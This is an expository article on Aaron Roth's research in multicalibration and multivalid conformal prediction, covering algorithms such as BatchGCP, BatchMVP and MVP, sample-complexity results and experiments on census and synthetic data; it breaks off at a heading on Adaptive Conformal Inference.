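# Aaron Roth's work on multicalibration and multivalid conformal prediction

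## From average guarantees to guarantees for every group

A predictive model is multicalibrated if its predictions are right on average within each of a large collection of overlapping groups, at each value the model predicts. A group is any subset of cases defined in advance by their features, such as women, people over 60, or women with a family history of diabetes. Multivalid conformal prediction applies the same standard to prediction sets, which are sets of possible labels meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, works on both with Christopher Jung, Georgy Noarov, Ramya Ramalingam and others.

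Standard methods for estimating a model's uncertainty give a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases. Roth objects that the average may not be what a doctor or patient cares about. In the blog post *Practical, Robust, and Equitable Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), he gives the example of personalised medicine, where one might want reliable predictions for women with a family history of diabetes and egg allergies. According to the description of his Simons Foundation public lecture, *Robust and Equitable Uncertainty Estimation*, standard tools "might paper over poor performance" on one medically relevant group if higher performance on another makes up for it.

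A method can meet its coverage target on average while falling far short for a smaller group. Suppose a method aims for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of its prediction sets should contain the true label. It covers 98% of people in a group that makes up 80% of the population, but only 58% of the remaining 20%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, yet the sets miss the true label for 42% of the smaller group, compared with 2% of the larger one.

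Roth and his co-authors make the same point from a patient's perspective in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020). A model predicts with 95% confidence that a drug will bring a patient's diastolic blood pressure to between 70 and 80 mm Hg. If the 95% took account of all the information the model has about her, she could read it as her own chance. If it is marginal, it means that 95% of all patients who take the drug end up in that range, and blood pressure may still tend to rise in people like her. Data can rarely support the first reading, because the same full set of features seldom appears twice, which leaves almost no evidence about the spread of outcomes for exactly that patient. Guarantees for groups are a compromise between the two readings.

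### Split conformal prediction

The marginal method that Roth set out to strengthen is conformal prediction. A classifier with k labels has 2^k possible prediction sets, and conformal prediction reduces the choice among them to the choice of one number. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate label y fits the model's prediction for a case with features x. For a numerical label the simplest score is the distance |f(x) − y| between prediction and label.
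2. Compute the score on labelled cases held out from training, and find the threshold that the target share of the scores does not exceed.
3. For a new case, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out patients and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 5 mm Hg and the model predicts 75 for a new patient, her prediction set runs from 70 to 80. If the order of the 100 patients carries no information (the data are "exchangeable") and no two scores tie, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the prediction set contains her true value. More generally, Roth proves in the lecture notes *Uncertain* that with n held-out cases, coverage lies between the target and the target plus 1/(n + 1), averaged over the draw of both the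 held-out cases and the new one.

The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor one needs wider sets to reach 90% coverage. But everyone gets the same threshold and, with the simple distance score, the same interval width, even if some groups are much harder to predict than others. A separate threshold for each group would solve the problem if no groups overlapped. Roth pointed out in a second blog post, *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), that when groups do overlap, one can conservatively give each person the largest threshold of any group they belong to, but the resulting sets cover too often. His remedy is to learn a function that assigns each case its threshold, using the algorithms BatchGCP and BatchMVP for a fixed sample and MVP for a stream of data.

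Learning such a function takes a loss to minimise. The threshold in step 2 is a quantile: the q-quantile of a distribution is the value with a share q of the distribution at or below it. Pinball loss is smallest, on average, at exactly that value. For a threshold t and an observed score y it equals

- q(y − t) if y is above t,
- (1 − q)(t − y) if y is at or below t.

For q = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the threshold t is below the score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising t slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above t and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each score below. The two effects balance when nine scores lie below t for every one above.

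### Calibration and multicalibration

The techniques for handling overlapping groups came from research on algorithmic fairness, which first applied them to predictions of averages and probabilities. The starting point there is calibration. A model f is calibrated if, among the cases given the prediction v, the average outcome is v:

E[y | f(x) = v] = v, for every v.

On the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. This is stronger than a marginal guarantee, which only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. In his notes, Roth describes a forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain after every wet day and 0% after every dry one. Over T days, the average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at most 1/T, so the forecaster does very well by the marginal standard while knowing nothing about the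 weather. The forecaster fails calibration as soon as a dry day follows a wet one, because that day had a forecast of 100%. Calibration is still a weak test, since a model that predicts the overall average for everyone passes it.

Multicalibration asks for calibration inside every group G in a given collection at once:

E[y | f(x) = v, x in G] = v, for every v and every G.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum defined multicalibration in 2018 and gave the first efficient algorithm for achieving it from a sample. Jung and colleagues also trace the idea to work on sequential forecasting by Lehrer (2001) and by Sandroni and colleagues (2003), whose results include multicalibration as a special case but give no efficient way to compute it. Roth and his co-authors extended the idea from means to variances, quantiles and prediction sets, and worked out which other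 statistics it can apply to.

The collection of groups determines how strict the standard is, and useful collections lie between two extremes. If the only group is the whole population, the standard is ordinary calibration. If every possible subset is a group, only the true conditional average for each case would meet the standard, and no finite sample is enough to determine those averages.

### Correcting a model with patches

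The algorithms repair an existing model by patches. A patch shifts the model's output by a constant on one subset of cases. Take a subset S that contains a share P of all cases, and let D be the bias there, the average of y − f(x) over S. Adding D to every prediction in S removes the bias. It also lowers the model's squared error by exactly P × D², and the proof takes three lines:

- For a single case in S, the squared error falls by (f(x) − y)² − (f(x) + D − y)² = 2D(y − f(x)) − D².
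- The average of y − f(x) over S is D, so the average fall over S is 2D² − D² = D².
- Nothing changes outside S, so the fall over the whole population is P × D².

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for everyone in a population of two equal groups whose true rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The model is calibrated overall, because the average outcome is 0.5, but it is off by 0.2 in each group. Its squared error is 0.25, since every outcome is 0 or 1 and so lies 0.5 away from the prediction. A patch that adds 0.2 to the first group's predictions lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, and one that subtracts 0.2 from the second group's predictions lowers it by another 0.02. The patched model has a squared error of 0.21, the lowest that any model can reach knowing only the group. In this example, correcting the bias in each group makes the model both fairer to the groups and more accurate.

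Two patches were enough because the groups did not overlap. When groups overlap, correcting one also changes the predictions for some members of the others. Suppose the population splits into four equal quarters by sex and age, and the named groups are women and people over 60. The true rate is 0.9 for women over 60 and 0.5 for everyone else, so it averages 0.7 in each named group. The model again starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone.

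| | Women over 60 | Younger women | Men over 60 | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch women by +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch over-60s by +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Patch women by −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

Each patch reopens a gap half as large in the other group. The process settles because every patch lowers the squared error, which starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. If the algorithm stops once P × D² is below α for every group, it needs at most 1/α patches. In the limit, both named groups have the right average, but the prediction for women over 60 is 0.77 when the true value is 0.9. The guarantee does not cover them because they are not one of the named groups.

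The patches in the table correct only the average of each group, a condition called multiaccuracy that is weaker than multicalibration. Because these patches add up, a single least-squares fit with one adjustable constant per group can replace the loop. Multicalibration requires patching smaller sets, each made up of the members of one group who share a predicted value. In the example, the over-60s with a prediction of 0.7 after the first patch are exactly the older women, whose rate is 0.9, so a second patch raises their prediction to 0.9. The women still at 0.7 are the younger ones, and a third patch returns their prediction to 0.5, which makes every prediction correct.

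Such patches can create new predicted values and split the population into ever smaller pieces, which slows progress. Roth's version of the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore rounds predictions to a grid with spacing α, and it stops after fewer than 4/α² patches. It guarantees that the average squared calibration error within a group is at most α divided by the group's share of the population. This worst-case guarantee is weak for small groups unless α is very small. For α = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the bound is 0.2, which allows a typical error of about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

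### Which statistics can be multicalibrated

The patch argument relies on a property of averages: if two sets of people both have an average outcome of 0.6, so does their union. Calibration requires this property because it is checked on the pool of all cases that share a prediction. Variance lacks it. Take two cases, one whose label is certain to be 0 and one whose label is certain to be 1. Each has variance 0, so a perfect model would predict a variance of 0 for both. But when they are pooled in equal parts, their labels have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The perfect model therefore fails the calibration test, so no algorithm can be expected to pass it.

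Jung and colleagues found this counterexample in 2020. Algorithms for means and quantiles existed by 2022, but it was still unclear whether a general rule covered both. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) showed that, under mild technical conditions, a continuous statistic whose value is a single number can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable, meaning that it minimizes the expected value of some loss function. The mean minimizes expected squared error and quantiles minimize expected pinball loss, but no loss function works this way for variance.

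The proof uses a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues, which shows that a continuous statistic is elicitable exactly when mixing two distributions with the same value of the statistic always gives a distribution with that value too. The theorem also provides the identification function that an algorithm needs. Its average is zero when the prediction is right, positive when the prediction is too high, and negative when it is too low. For a mean, this function is the prediction minus the outcome. For a quantile, it is the share of outcomes at or below the prediction, minus the target share. Noarov and Roth replaced the bias D with this function and obtained one general algorithm for the batch setting, where the model learns once from a fixed sample, and another for the online setting, where each true label arrives after its prediction.

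Conditional value at risk, a central measure of financial risk, is the average loss in the worst cases beyond a chosen quantile. The theorem implies that it cannot be multicalibrated alone, but it can be multicalibrated together with that quantile.

Jung and colleagues had already used this kind of pairing to work around the problem with variance. The pooled variance of several sets is the average of their variances plus the spread between their means. In the counterexample, the whole 0.25 comes from the spread. When the sets have the same mean, the spread is zero, so the pooled variance is the average of their variances. Higher moments, which describe further features of a distribution's shape, average in the same way. Jung and colleagues therefore ask for the pair to be calibrated, meaning that both predictions should be correct among the members of a group who received the same predicted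 mean and variance.

The mean and variance predictions depend on each other. The variance predictions estimate the squared distance between each label and its predicted mean, while the mean predictions must be right on every set of people who share a predicted variance. The algorithm alternates between the two, correcting each against the current version of the other, and provably converges after a small number of rounds. One use of the result is to identify groups whose outcomes the available features predict poorly, since their members receive visibly higher predicted variances.

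The other use is to build prediction intervals that hold within every group. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least a share 1 − δ of outcomes from any distribution fall within √(variance/δ) of the mean. Jung and colleagues show that calibrated predictions of the mean and variance can replace the true values in this bound. The resulting intervals are valid but wide. With a standard deviation of 5 mm Hg and a 90% target, Chebyshev gives a margin of ±15.8 mm Hg, while a normal distribution would need only ±8.2. Roth's later work on prediction sets avoids this extra width by calibrating the quantile of the nonconformity score directly.

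### The lecture notes

Roth gathered much of this material in *Uncertain: Modern Topics in Uncertainty Estimation*, working notes for a class. The notes are an incomplete draft, and Roth's web page for them warns "Reader beware". The chapter on topics beyond means, quantiles and calibration, where elicitability would belong, has only a short introduction and two empty headings.

Part I, "Foundations", moves from marginal guarantees to calibration and then to guarantees for many groups, in both the batch and the online setting. Its last chapter replaces groups with a collection of arbitrary numerical functions of the features and gives the condition under which multicalibration makes a model as accurate as any model could be. The condition is that wherever the best possible predictor beats a constant prediction, some function in the collection does too. Part II, "Applications", covers conformal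 prediction, changes in the population between training and use, choosing actions based on predictions, and what to do when equally good models disagree about a person.

Roth repeatedly starts with a guarantee that is too weak and then shows what is wrong with it. He introduces the first goal, matching the overall mean, partly "as a straw man". The chapter on conformal prediction starts with marginal coverage on average over possible calibration samples, then asks for coverage that holds with high probability for the sample actually drawn, and then for coverage within each group. But a method can meet even this last requirement without looking at the data. If it outputs the set of all labels 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, it has 90% coverage in every group. Multivalid coverage, the final requirement, rules this out by requiring the target rate within every group and for every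 value of the threshold used.

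## Prediction sets learned from a fixed sample, and the data they need

Jung, Noarov, Ramalingam and Roth gave two algorithms for the batch setting in their 2022 paper *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. BatchGCP is designed to reach the target coverage within every group, and BatchMVP is designed to reach full multivalid coverage. Both learn a function f(x) that gives each case its own threshold, without changing the model or the nonconformity score.

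Foygel Barber and colleagues (2020) proposed giving each person the largest threshold of any of their groups. Suppose women need a threshold of 6 mm Hg for 90% coverage and people over 60 need 8. Women over 60 then get a threshold of 8, which pushes coverage among women as a whole above 90%. The Chebyshev intervals of Jung and colleagues are also too wide. An algorithm for data streams by Gupta and colleagues (2022) avoids the extra width, but using it in the batch setting means storing its state after every labelled case and picking a stored state at random for each new prediction.

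### BatchGCP

BatchGCP starts from any threshold function f₀ and learns one amount λ for each group:

f(x) = f₀(x) + the sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x.

Suppose the starting threshold is 5 mm Hg and the fitted amounts are +1 for women and +2 for people over 60. A woman over 60 gets a threshold of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, so if the model predicts 75, her prediction set runs from 67 to 83. A man over 60 gets 7 and a younger woman gets 6.

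The algorithm chooses all the amounts together by minimising the average pinball loss on the labelled sample. This is a convex problem with one unknown per group, which standard software solves quickly.

At the minimum, coverage must be exactly on target in every group. Suppose it were only 87% among women. Raising their thresholds slightly would lower the loss by 0.9 per unit for the 13% of scores above the threshold and raise it by 0.1 per unit for the 87% below. The average loss among women would fall by 0.117 − 0.087 = 0.03 per unit. Increasing λ for women raises only their thresholds, so the loss was not yet at its minimum. The same argument rules out over-coverage, and it applies to every group, however much the groups overlap.

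As with averages, the guarantee applies only to the groups that were named. If half of all women are over 60, BatchGCP could cover 80% of the older women and 100% of the younger ones and still meet a 90% target for women. Naming the older women as a group prevents this, but gives BatchGCP one more amount to learn.

Coverage is exact for the distribution on which the algorithm minimises the loss. With a finite sample, coverage for new cases is only approximate. The 2022 paper bounds the error with high probability over the draw of the sample, and the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size. A variant by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès instead guarantees coverage on average over draws of the calibration sample, so a particular sample may still give too little coverage.

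### BatchMVP

BatchGCP may still cover too many of the women with a threshold of 6 and too few of those with a threshold of 8. BatchMVP corrects such errors one at a time. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, rounds the starting thresholds to a grid with spacing 1/m, and then repeats three steps:

1. For each pair of a group g and a threshold value v, take the cases in g whose threshold is v. Multiply their share of all cases by the square of the gap between their coverage and the target.
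2. Find the pair with the largest result.
3. Patch it, by moving the threshold for those cases to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to the target.

The loop stops when, for every group, the results for all its threshold values add up to at most a chosen tolerance α.

As with multicalibration for means, the proof that the loop ends relies on a loss that falls with every patch, here the pinball loss. It also relies on a smoothness assumption that, whatever a case's features, the chance that its score falls in an interval of width w is at most ρw. Suppose coverage on the patched cases is off by an amount a. Moving their threshold to correct this lowers their average loss at a rate equal to the remaining gap, and by the smoothness assumption the gap closes by at most ρ per unit of movement. Their average loss therefore falls by at least the area of a triangle with height a and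 base a/ρ, which is a²/(2ρ). If the patched cases make up a share P of the population, the overall loss falls by at least P × a²/(2ρ). Without the assumption, many scores could lie just beyond the threshold, and a tiny move could close a large gap while hardly changing the loss.

Until the loop stops, some group's results add up to more than α. They are spread over m + 1 grid values, so the worst pair of group and grid value contributes at least α/(m + 1). Rounding the patch to the grid reduces the gain slightly. With m = 8ρ²/α, the loss still falls by at least α²/(32ρ³) per round, and since it lies between 0 and 1, the loop ends within 32ρ³/α² rounds. Adding random noise to the scores can enforce smoothness, but a small amount of noise may leave ρ large, and the bound grows with ρ³.

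When the loop ends, the coverage error for any pair of group and threshold is at most

√(α / the pair's share of all cases).

For α = 0.0001, coverage can be off by at most 2 percentage points for a pair that contains a quarter of all cases, but by up to 10 points for a pair that contains 1% of them. Some weakening of the guarantee for rare groups is unavoidable, because a sample contains few of their members from which to measure coverage.

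### How the two algorithms performed

The paper compares both algorithms with split conformal prediction and with the largest-threshold method, at a coverage target of 90%. The first experiment uses synthetic data with ten yes-or-no features. Each feature defines two groups, the cases with it and the cases without it, which makes 20 overlapping groups. The features also add noise to the label, and the tenth adds ten times as much variance as the first. Each of the 50 runs used 5,000 cases to train a linear model, another 15,000 to set the thresholds and 20,000 for testing.

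BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and BatchMVP's was within about one percentage point. Split conformal prediction covered too few cases in the noisy groups and too many in the low-noise ones, and the largest-threshold method covered too many in nearly all groups. BatchMVP needed 45.5 rounds on average, whereas the worst-case bound for α = 0.0001 is 3.2 billion rounds even with the smoothest possible scores (ρ = 1).

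The second experiment predicts income from 2018 census survey data for the ten largest US states, with five groups defined by race and two by sex. In California, BatchGCP and BatchMVP both had coverage very close to the target in all seven groups, and BatchGCP was slightly closer. Split conformal prediction under-covered some groups and over-covered others, while the largest-threshold method generally produced much larger prediction sets. BatchMVP averaged 10.6 rounds in California and between 9.7 and 13.2 in the other nine states. Both algorithms ran in seconds on tens of thousands of cases.

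These results are stronger evidence that the algorithms work for large groups than for small ones. The researchers left out the four race categories with the least data and did not include combinations such as Asian women as groups. The proven error bounds are also too loose to explain the measured accuracy. For the synthetic experiment's 15,000 cases and 20 groups, the bounds allow coverage errors of more than 100 percentage points, so the evidence at this scale comes from the measurements.

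On the synthetic data, BatchGCP's coverage at each threshold value was nearly as accurate as BatchMVP's, although BatchGCP has no guarantee of this. This is possibly because the noise in that experiment builds up feature by feature, much as BatchGCP's thresholds do. On the census data, which have no such built-in structure, BatchMVP was more accurate at each threshold value. For someone who only needs coverage within each group, BatchGCP looks like the better choice, since it is simpler and its group coverage was at least as good in both comparisons.

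### How many labelled cases multicalibration needs

The minimum amount of data needed for multicalibration was an open question, even for predictions of means, until Collina and colleagues answered it up to logarithmic factors in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). They measure error by expected calibration error (ECE). For each group and predicted value, they multiply the size of the average bias by the share of all cases that are in the group and receive that prediction. A group's error is the sum of these products over all predicted values, and the multicalibration error ε is the largest error of any group.

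Multicalibration with error ε takes about ε⁻³ labelled cases, while plain calibration takes about ε⁻². For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 cases against 400. Plain calibration needs fewer because a model can predict the overall average for everyone, which means estimating only one number. The best earlier guarantees for multicalibration ranged from ε⁻⁷ for the original 2018 algorithm, or 1.28 billion cases at ε = 0.05, down to ε⁻³ for a recent algorithm designed for data streams. The new result was a proof that no algorithm can improve on the ε⁻³ rate.

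The proof uses a population with about 1/ε equally common types of case, ordered so that the true rate rises from one type to the next. Each rate also contains a hidden shift of about ε. Because the rates rise, any prediction is too high for the types before some point in the order and too low for those after it. A group containing exactly the types before that point would expose the error. Collina and colleagues construct a small collection of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every such split, so a multicalibrated model's predictions must be close enough to the true rates, on average, to reveal the pattern of shifts. Detecting a shift of size ε in one rate takes about 1/ε² cases of that type, so all 1/ε types together take about 1/ε³ cases, or 20 × 400 = 8,000 for ε = 0.05.

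The result applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, up to any fixed power of 1/ε. The hard example uses far fewer groups, only a power of log(1/ε). If the number of groups k is fixed, the rate returns to ε⁻², because the groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and a model can predict the average outcome in each, using about 2^k/ε² cases. At ε = 0.05, this approach needs the smaller sample only up to four groups, where it takes 6,400 cases, compared with 12,800 for five groups.

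Small groups raise the requirement far above 8,000. ECE weights each group's bias by the group's size, so a group with 5% of the population can never have an error above 0.05, however bad its predictions are. Keeping the average bias within such a group below 0.05 requires ε = 0.0025, which makes ε⁻³ equal to 64 million.

The same rate of ε⁻³ holds for quantiles when the distribution's density is bounded, so the result is relevant to the thresholds of prediction sets. Here the error is the gap between actual and target coverage. BatchMVP reaches an error of at most ε if α = ε², but the sample size in its 2022 convergence proof grows as 1/α⁶, or ε⁻¹², much faster than the ε⁻³ that is possible in principle.

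Statistics that can only be calibrated together need more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied sequences of k statistics in which each is defined relative to the ones before it. They proved that about ε^−(k+2) cases are necessary and sufficient under regularity conditions. Calibrating a quantile together with conditional value at risk requires about ε⁻⁴ cases, or 160,000 at ε = 0.05. Calibrating mean, variance and skewness together requires about ε⁻⁵, or 3.2 million.

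### Removing the randomness

The algorithms that first reached ε⁻³ produce randomised predictors. They process the sample as a stream, producing a new prediction rule after each case, and the final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each prediction. The rules may themselves be randomised. Two people with identical features can therefore receive different predictions by chance. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that this "sits uneasily" with multicalibration as a standard of trustworthiness, and that it complicates auditing, reproducibility and decisions based on the predictions. The best earlier method with fixed predictions needed about ε⁻⁶ cases, or 64 million at ε = 0.05.

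Flipping the coins once, during training, and keeping the results can fail to solve the problem, as Noarov and Roth show with a two-point example. Half of all cases are of type A, whose outcome is always 0, and half are of type B, whose outcome is always 1. A randomised predictor gives type A the prediction 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the prediction 2/3 with probability 1/3. For type B, these probabilities are swapped. Among cases that receive 1/3, two-thirds are of type A and one-third are of type B, so the average outcome is 1/3. Among cases that receive 2/3, the average outcome is likewise 2/3, so the randomised predictor is perfectly calibrated.

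Once the coins are fixed, each type always receives the same value, and the mixture that made the predictor calibrated disappears:

| Fixed prediction for A | Fixed prediction for B | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Fixing the coins would do little harm if every type were rare, because the errors from many independent flips largely cancel. If a type is common, the sample contains enough examples to estimate its average outcome directly. But with only ε⁻³ cases, fixing the coins is safe only for types that make up less than about ε³ of the population, and direct estimation works only for those above about ε. At ε = 0.05, neither works for a type whose share is between 0.0125% and 5%.

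Noarov and Roth close this gap by using whatever information the sample offers about each type. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each type's average outcome from one part of the sample. Types that appear often get narrow intervals, while those that appear once or never get the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Train a randomised predictor on a second part, allowing it to predict only values in or near each type's interval.
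3. Use a third part to divide the types not seen in step 1 into a finite number of cells, most of them small.
4. Make one random draw for each cell, and one for each type seen in step 1, and keep the results permanently.

The more common a type is, the less its coin flip can now change its prediction, so fixing the flips adds only a small error. In the two-point example, the interval for type A soon shrinks towards 0 and the one for type B towards 1, which rules out both 1/3 and 2/3. The resulting predictor needs about ε⁻³ cases, as many as the best randomised predictors, and its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of groups. People with identical recorded features always receive the same prediction, but people whose features differ slightly may fall into different cells, and their predictions can then differ because of a coin flip made during training.

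Randomised predictors do need less data than deterministic ones for a weaker guarantee, calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration over the whole population and predictions that are right on average within each group. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, proved that randomised predictors need about ε^(−5/2) cases, while deterministic ones need about ε^(−8/3) when the number of groups is a fixed power of 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 these rates give roughly 1,800 and 2,900 cases, both far fewer than full multicalibration needs.

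All these algorithms for multicalibration work through a list of groups, or a finite list that approximates it, which is impractical if the groups are, for example, all those that a small decision tree can describe. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gave an algorithm that instead calls a standard learning routine to search for the group with the largest weighted error. It uses about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the collection of groups is, and its predictions can be deterministic if the possible inputs have a computable order. Working through a list takes only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, the search algorithm uses 3.2 million cases and the list 168,000. Okoroafor proved that for collections this complex, algorithms that rely on a polynomial number of such searches need the extra cases.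 For some collections of groups, learning a multicalibrated predictor is computationally feasible, but even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard.

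## Prediction sets for a stream of data that may be adversarial

The batch algorithms assume that future cases resemble the sample. That assumption fails early in a pandemic, the example with which Gupta, Jung and colleagues, Roth among them, open *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021). Doctors need predictions before they have much data, the disease reaches new populations, and outcomes change as treatment improves. In the online setting, an algorithm handles one case at a time, and every round has four steps:

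1. The algorithm fixes a nonconformity score with values between 0 and 1. The score may come from a model trained on all earlier cases.
2. An adversary who knows the score and the full history chooses a distribution for the next case. The algorithm receives the features but not the label.
3. The algorithm outputs a threshold, which determines the prediction set.
4. The true label arrives.

Letting an adversary choose the data means making no assumptions about how the data are generated. A guarantee that holds against every adversary therefore also holds under any drift, seasonal pattern or sudden break in real data. But without a fixed distribution, the chance of covering the next label is undefined, so coverage can only mean the share of labels in the sequence that fell inside their prediction sets. Random variation limits how close this share can get to the target. Even if each set has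 exactly a 90% chance of covering its label, the share typically misses 90% by 3 percentage points over 100 rounds and by 1 point over 900. This error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

### Ruling out trivial sets

An algorithm can still trivially meet a 90% coverage target by outputting all labels 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. On a stream, this doesn't require randomness. If the algorithm outputs the empty set on every tenth round and all labels on the others, coverage after T rounds is within about 1/T of 90%, whatever the data.

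In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) rule out the cheat by requiring multivalid coverage. They divide the range of thresholds into buckets of equal width, 40 in their experiments. For each group and bucket, they require coverage near 90% on the rounds where the example is in that group and the threshold is in that bucket. The cheat fails this requirement because it uses one threshold that always covers and one that never does, which gives 100% coverage in one bucket and 0% in another.

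No deterministic algorithm can meet this requirement on every sequence. An adversary can compute the next threshold and choose a score of 0 if it lies in the top bucket, or a score just above the threshold otherwise. The top bucket then has 100% coverage and all the others have 0%. The algorithm therefore has to randomise, so that the adversary knows the distribution of the next threshold but not its value. Noarov and Roth could remove the randomness from batch predictors, but it is necessary here.

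### The 2021 algorithms

*Online Multivalid Learning* gave online algorithms for means, for means paired with variances or higher moments, and for prediction intervals. All three rely on the same argument, which uses a surrogate loss that stays small only if the predictions are valid in every group. If the algorithm knew the adversary's distribution for the next round, it could predict the true mean, variance or quantile, and the loss would hardly grow. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some randomised prediction does equally well without that knowledge. The error bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of groups.

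To use the argument in practice, the algorithm must compute the randomised prediction in every round. A simple formula gives this prediction for means, and a linear program with five constraints gives it for variances. Intervals are harder because each one has two endpoints to choose. The 2021 algorithm solves an exponentially large linear program in every round by the ellipsoid method, which takes polynomial time in theory but is far too slow to use. Gupta and colleagues left simpler methods and experiments to later work.

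### One round of MVP

A year later, Bastani and colleagues, again including Roth, published a practical algorithm called MVP (MultiValid Prediction). It describes each prediction set by one threshold instead of two endpoints, which makes the algorithm simple again, like the one for means.

For every pair of group and bucket, MVP stores the number n of past rounds and a running coverage error V. A hit adds 0.1 to V and a miss subtracts 0.9. After 50 rounds with 47 hits, V is 4.7 − 2.7 = +2, because the target was 45 hits. Suppose the named groups are women and people over 60, and a woman over 60 arrives. MVP then takes these steps:

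1. For each bucket and each of her two groups, it computes the weight (e^(ηV/f(n)) − e^(−ηV/f(n))) / f(n). Here η is a small constant, and f(n) is √n times a logarithmic factor. The weight is positive if the pair has covered too often and negative if it has covered too seldom. It grows exponentially with the error, so the worst pairs count most.
2. It adds up the weights of her groups, which gives one total per bucket.
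3. It finds two neighbouring buckets whose totals have opposite signs. If all totals are positive, it outputs the threshold 0, and if all are negative, it outputs 1.
4. It draws one of two thresholds that lie on either side of the boundary between the two buckets, with odds that make the totals cancel on average.
5. When her label arrives, it updates n and V for the chosen bucket in both of her groups.

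Suppose the bucket from 0.275 to 0.3 has a total of −2 and the next one, from 0.3 to 0.325, has a total of +1. MVP chooses a threshold just below 0.3 with probability 1/3 and exactly 0.3 with probability 2/3, which makes the average total 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. The two thresholds give practically the same prediction set, so the draw affects which bucket the result goes into but hardly affects whether the set covers her label. Because the average total is zero, the adversary cannot make the errors grow systematically by choosing hits or misses.

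### What MVP guarantees

For a pair of group and bucket seen n times, MVP's expected coverage error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The 2021 interval algorithm guaranteed only √T/n over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a pair that occurs in 100 of 10,000 rounds has an error bound of 0.1 under MVP and 1 under the older algorithm, which is no guarantee because coverage error cannot exceed 1.

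However, MVP's bound also grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups times the number of buckets. With 20 groups and 40 buckets, the bound still exceeds 100 percentage points for a pair seen 100,000 times. Bastani and colleagues believe this factor comes from their analysis and not from the algorithm. A simpler variant of MVP has a bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and buckets, but it has the older √T/n rate. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

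Like BatchMVP, MVP needs a smoothness assumption. It assumes that the score is unlikely to fall between the two thresholds of step 4. If every score were exactly 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 would always cover and one just below it never would. The assumption is mild because the gap between the two thresholds can be made arbitrarily small with no downside.

A stricter condition in practice is that the true label must arrive before the next prediction, as it does for daily share prices but not for five-year medical follow-ups. But MVP needs no held-out calibration data, so the underlying model can train on every past case.

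### Experiments with groups and a change of state

Bastani and colleagues tested MVP at a 90% target. Their synthetic data have the same 20 groups as the batch experiment, defined by ten yes-or-no features, but here one feature makes the labels much noisier. It adds a variance of 3.0, while each of the others adds 0.1. Over 100 runs of 20,000 cases, MVP had the right coverage in every group. Split conformal prediction covered too few cases in the noisy group and too many in its low-noise counterpart. The largest-threshold method covered too many cases in every group except the noisy one, and its intervals were wider than MVP's in all 20 groups.

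MVP's intervals were narrower partly because it had more training data, while the other two methods set half of the cases aside for calibration. Even in a separate test with no groups, MVP's intervals were narrower than those of split conformal prediction.

The next test changed the population without warning. The researchers trained an income model on half of their Californian census data, used the other half to calibrate split conformal prediction and initialize MVP, and evaluated both methods on Pennsylvanians. Across 50 runs, MVP's coverage was very close to 90%, while split conformal prediction produced wider intervals and covered more than 90%. MVP received each Pennsylvanian's true income after predicting it, whereas split conformal prediction kept its Californian threshold, so the result shows the value of feedback more than the value of group guarantees.

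MVP did almost as well as competing methods on data that suited them. On 30,000 ImageNet photographs, its prediction sets contained 2.14 labels on average, compared with 2.05 for a method designed for image classification, and both methods' sets included the correct label slightly more than 90% of the time.

### MVP and Adaptive Conformal Inference

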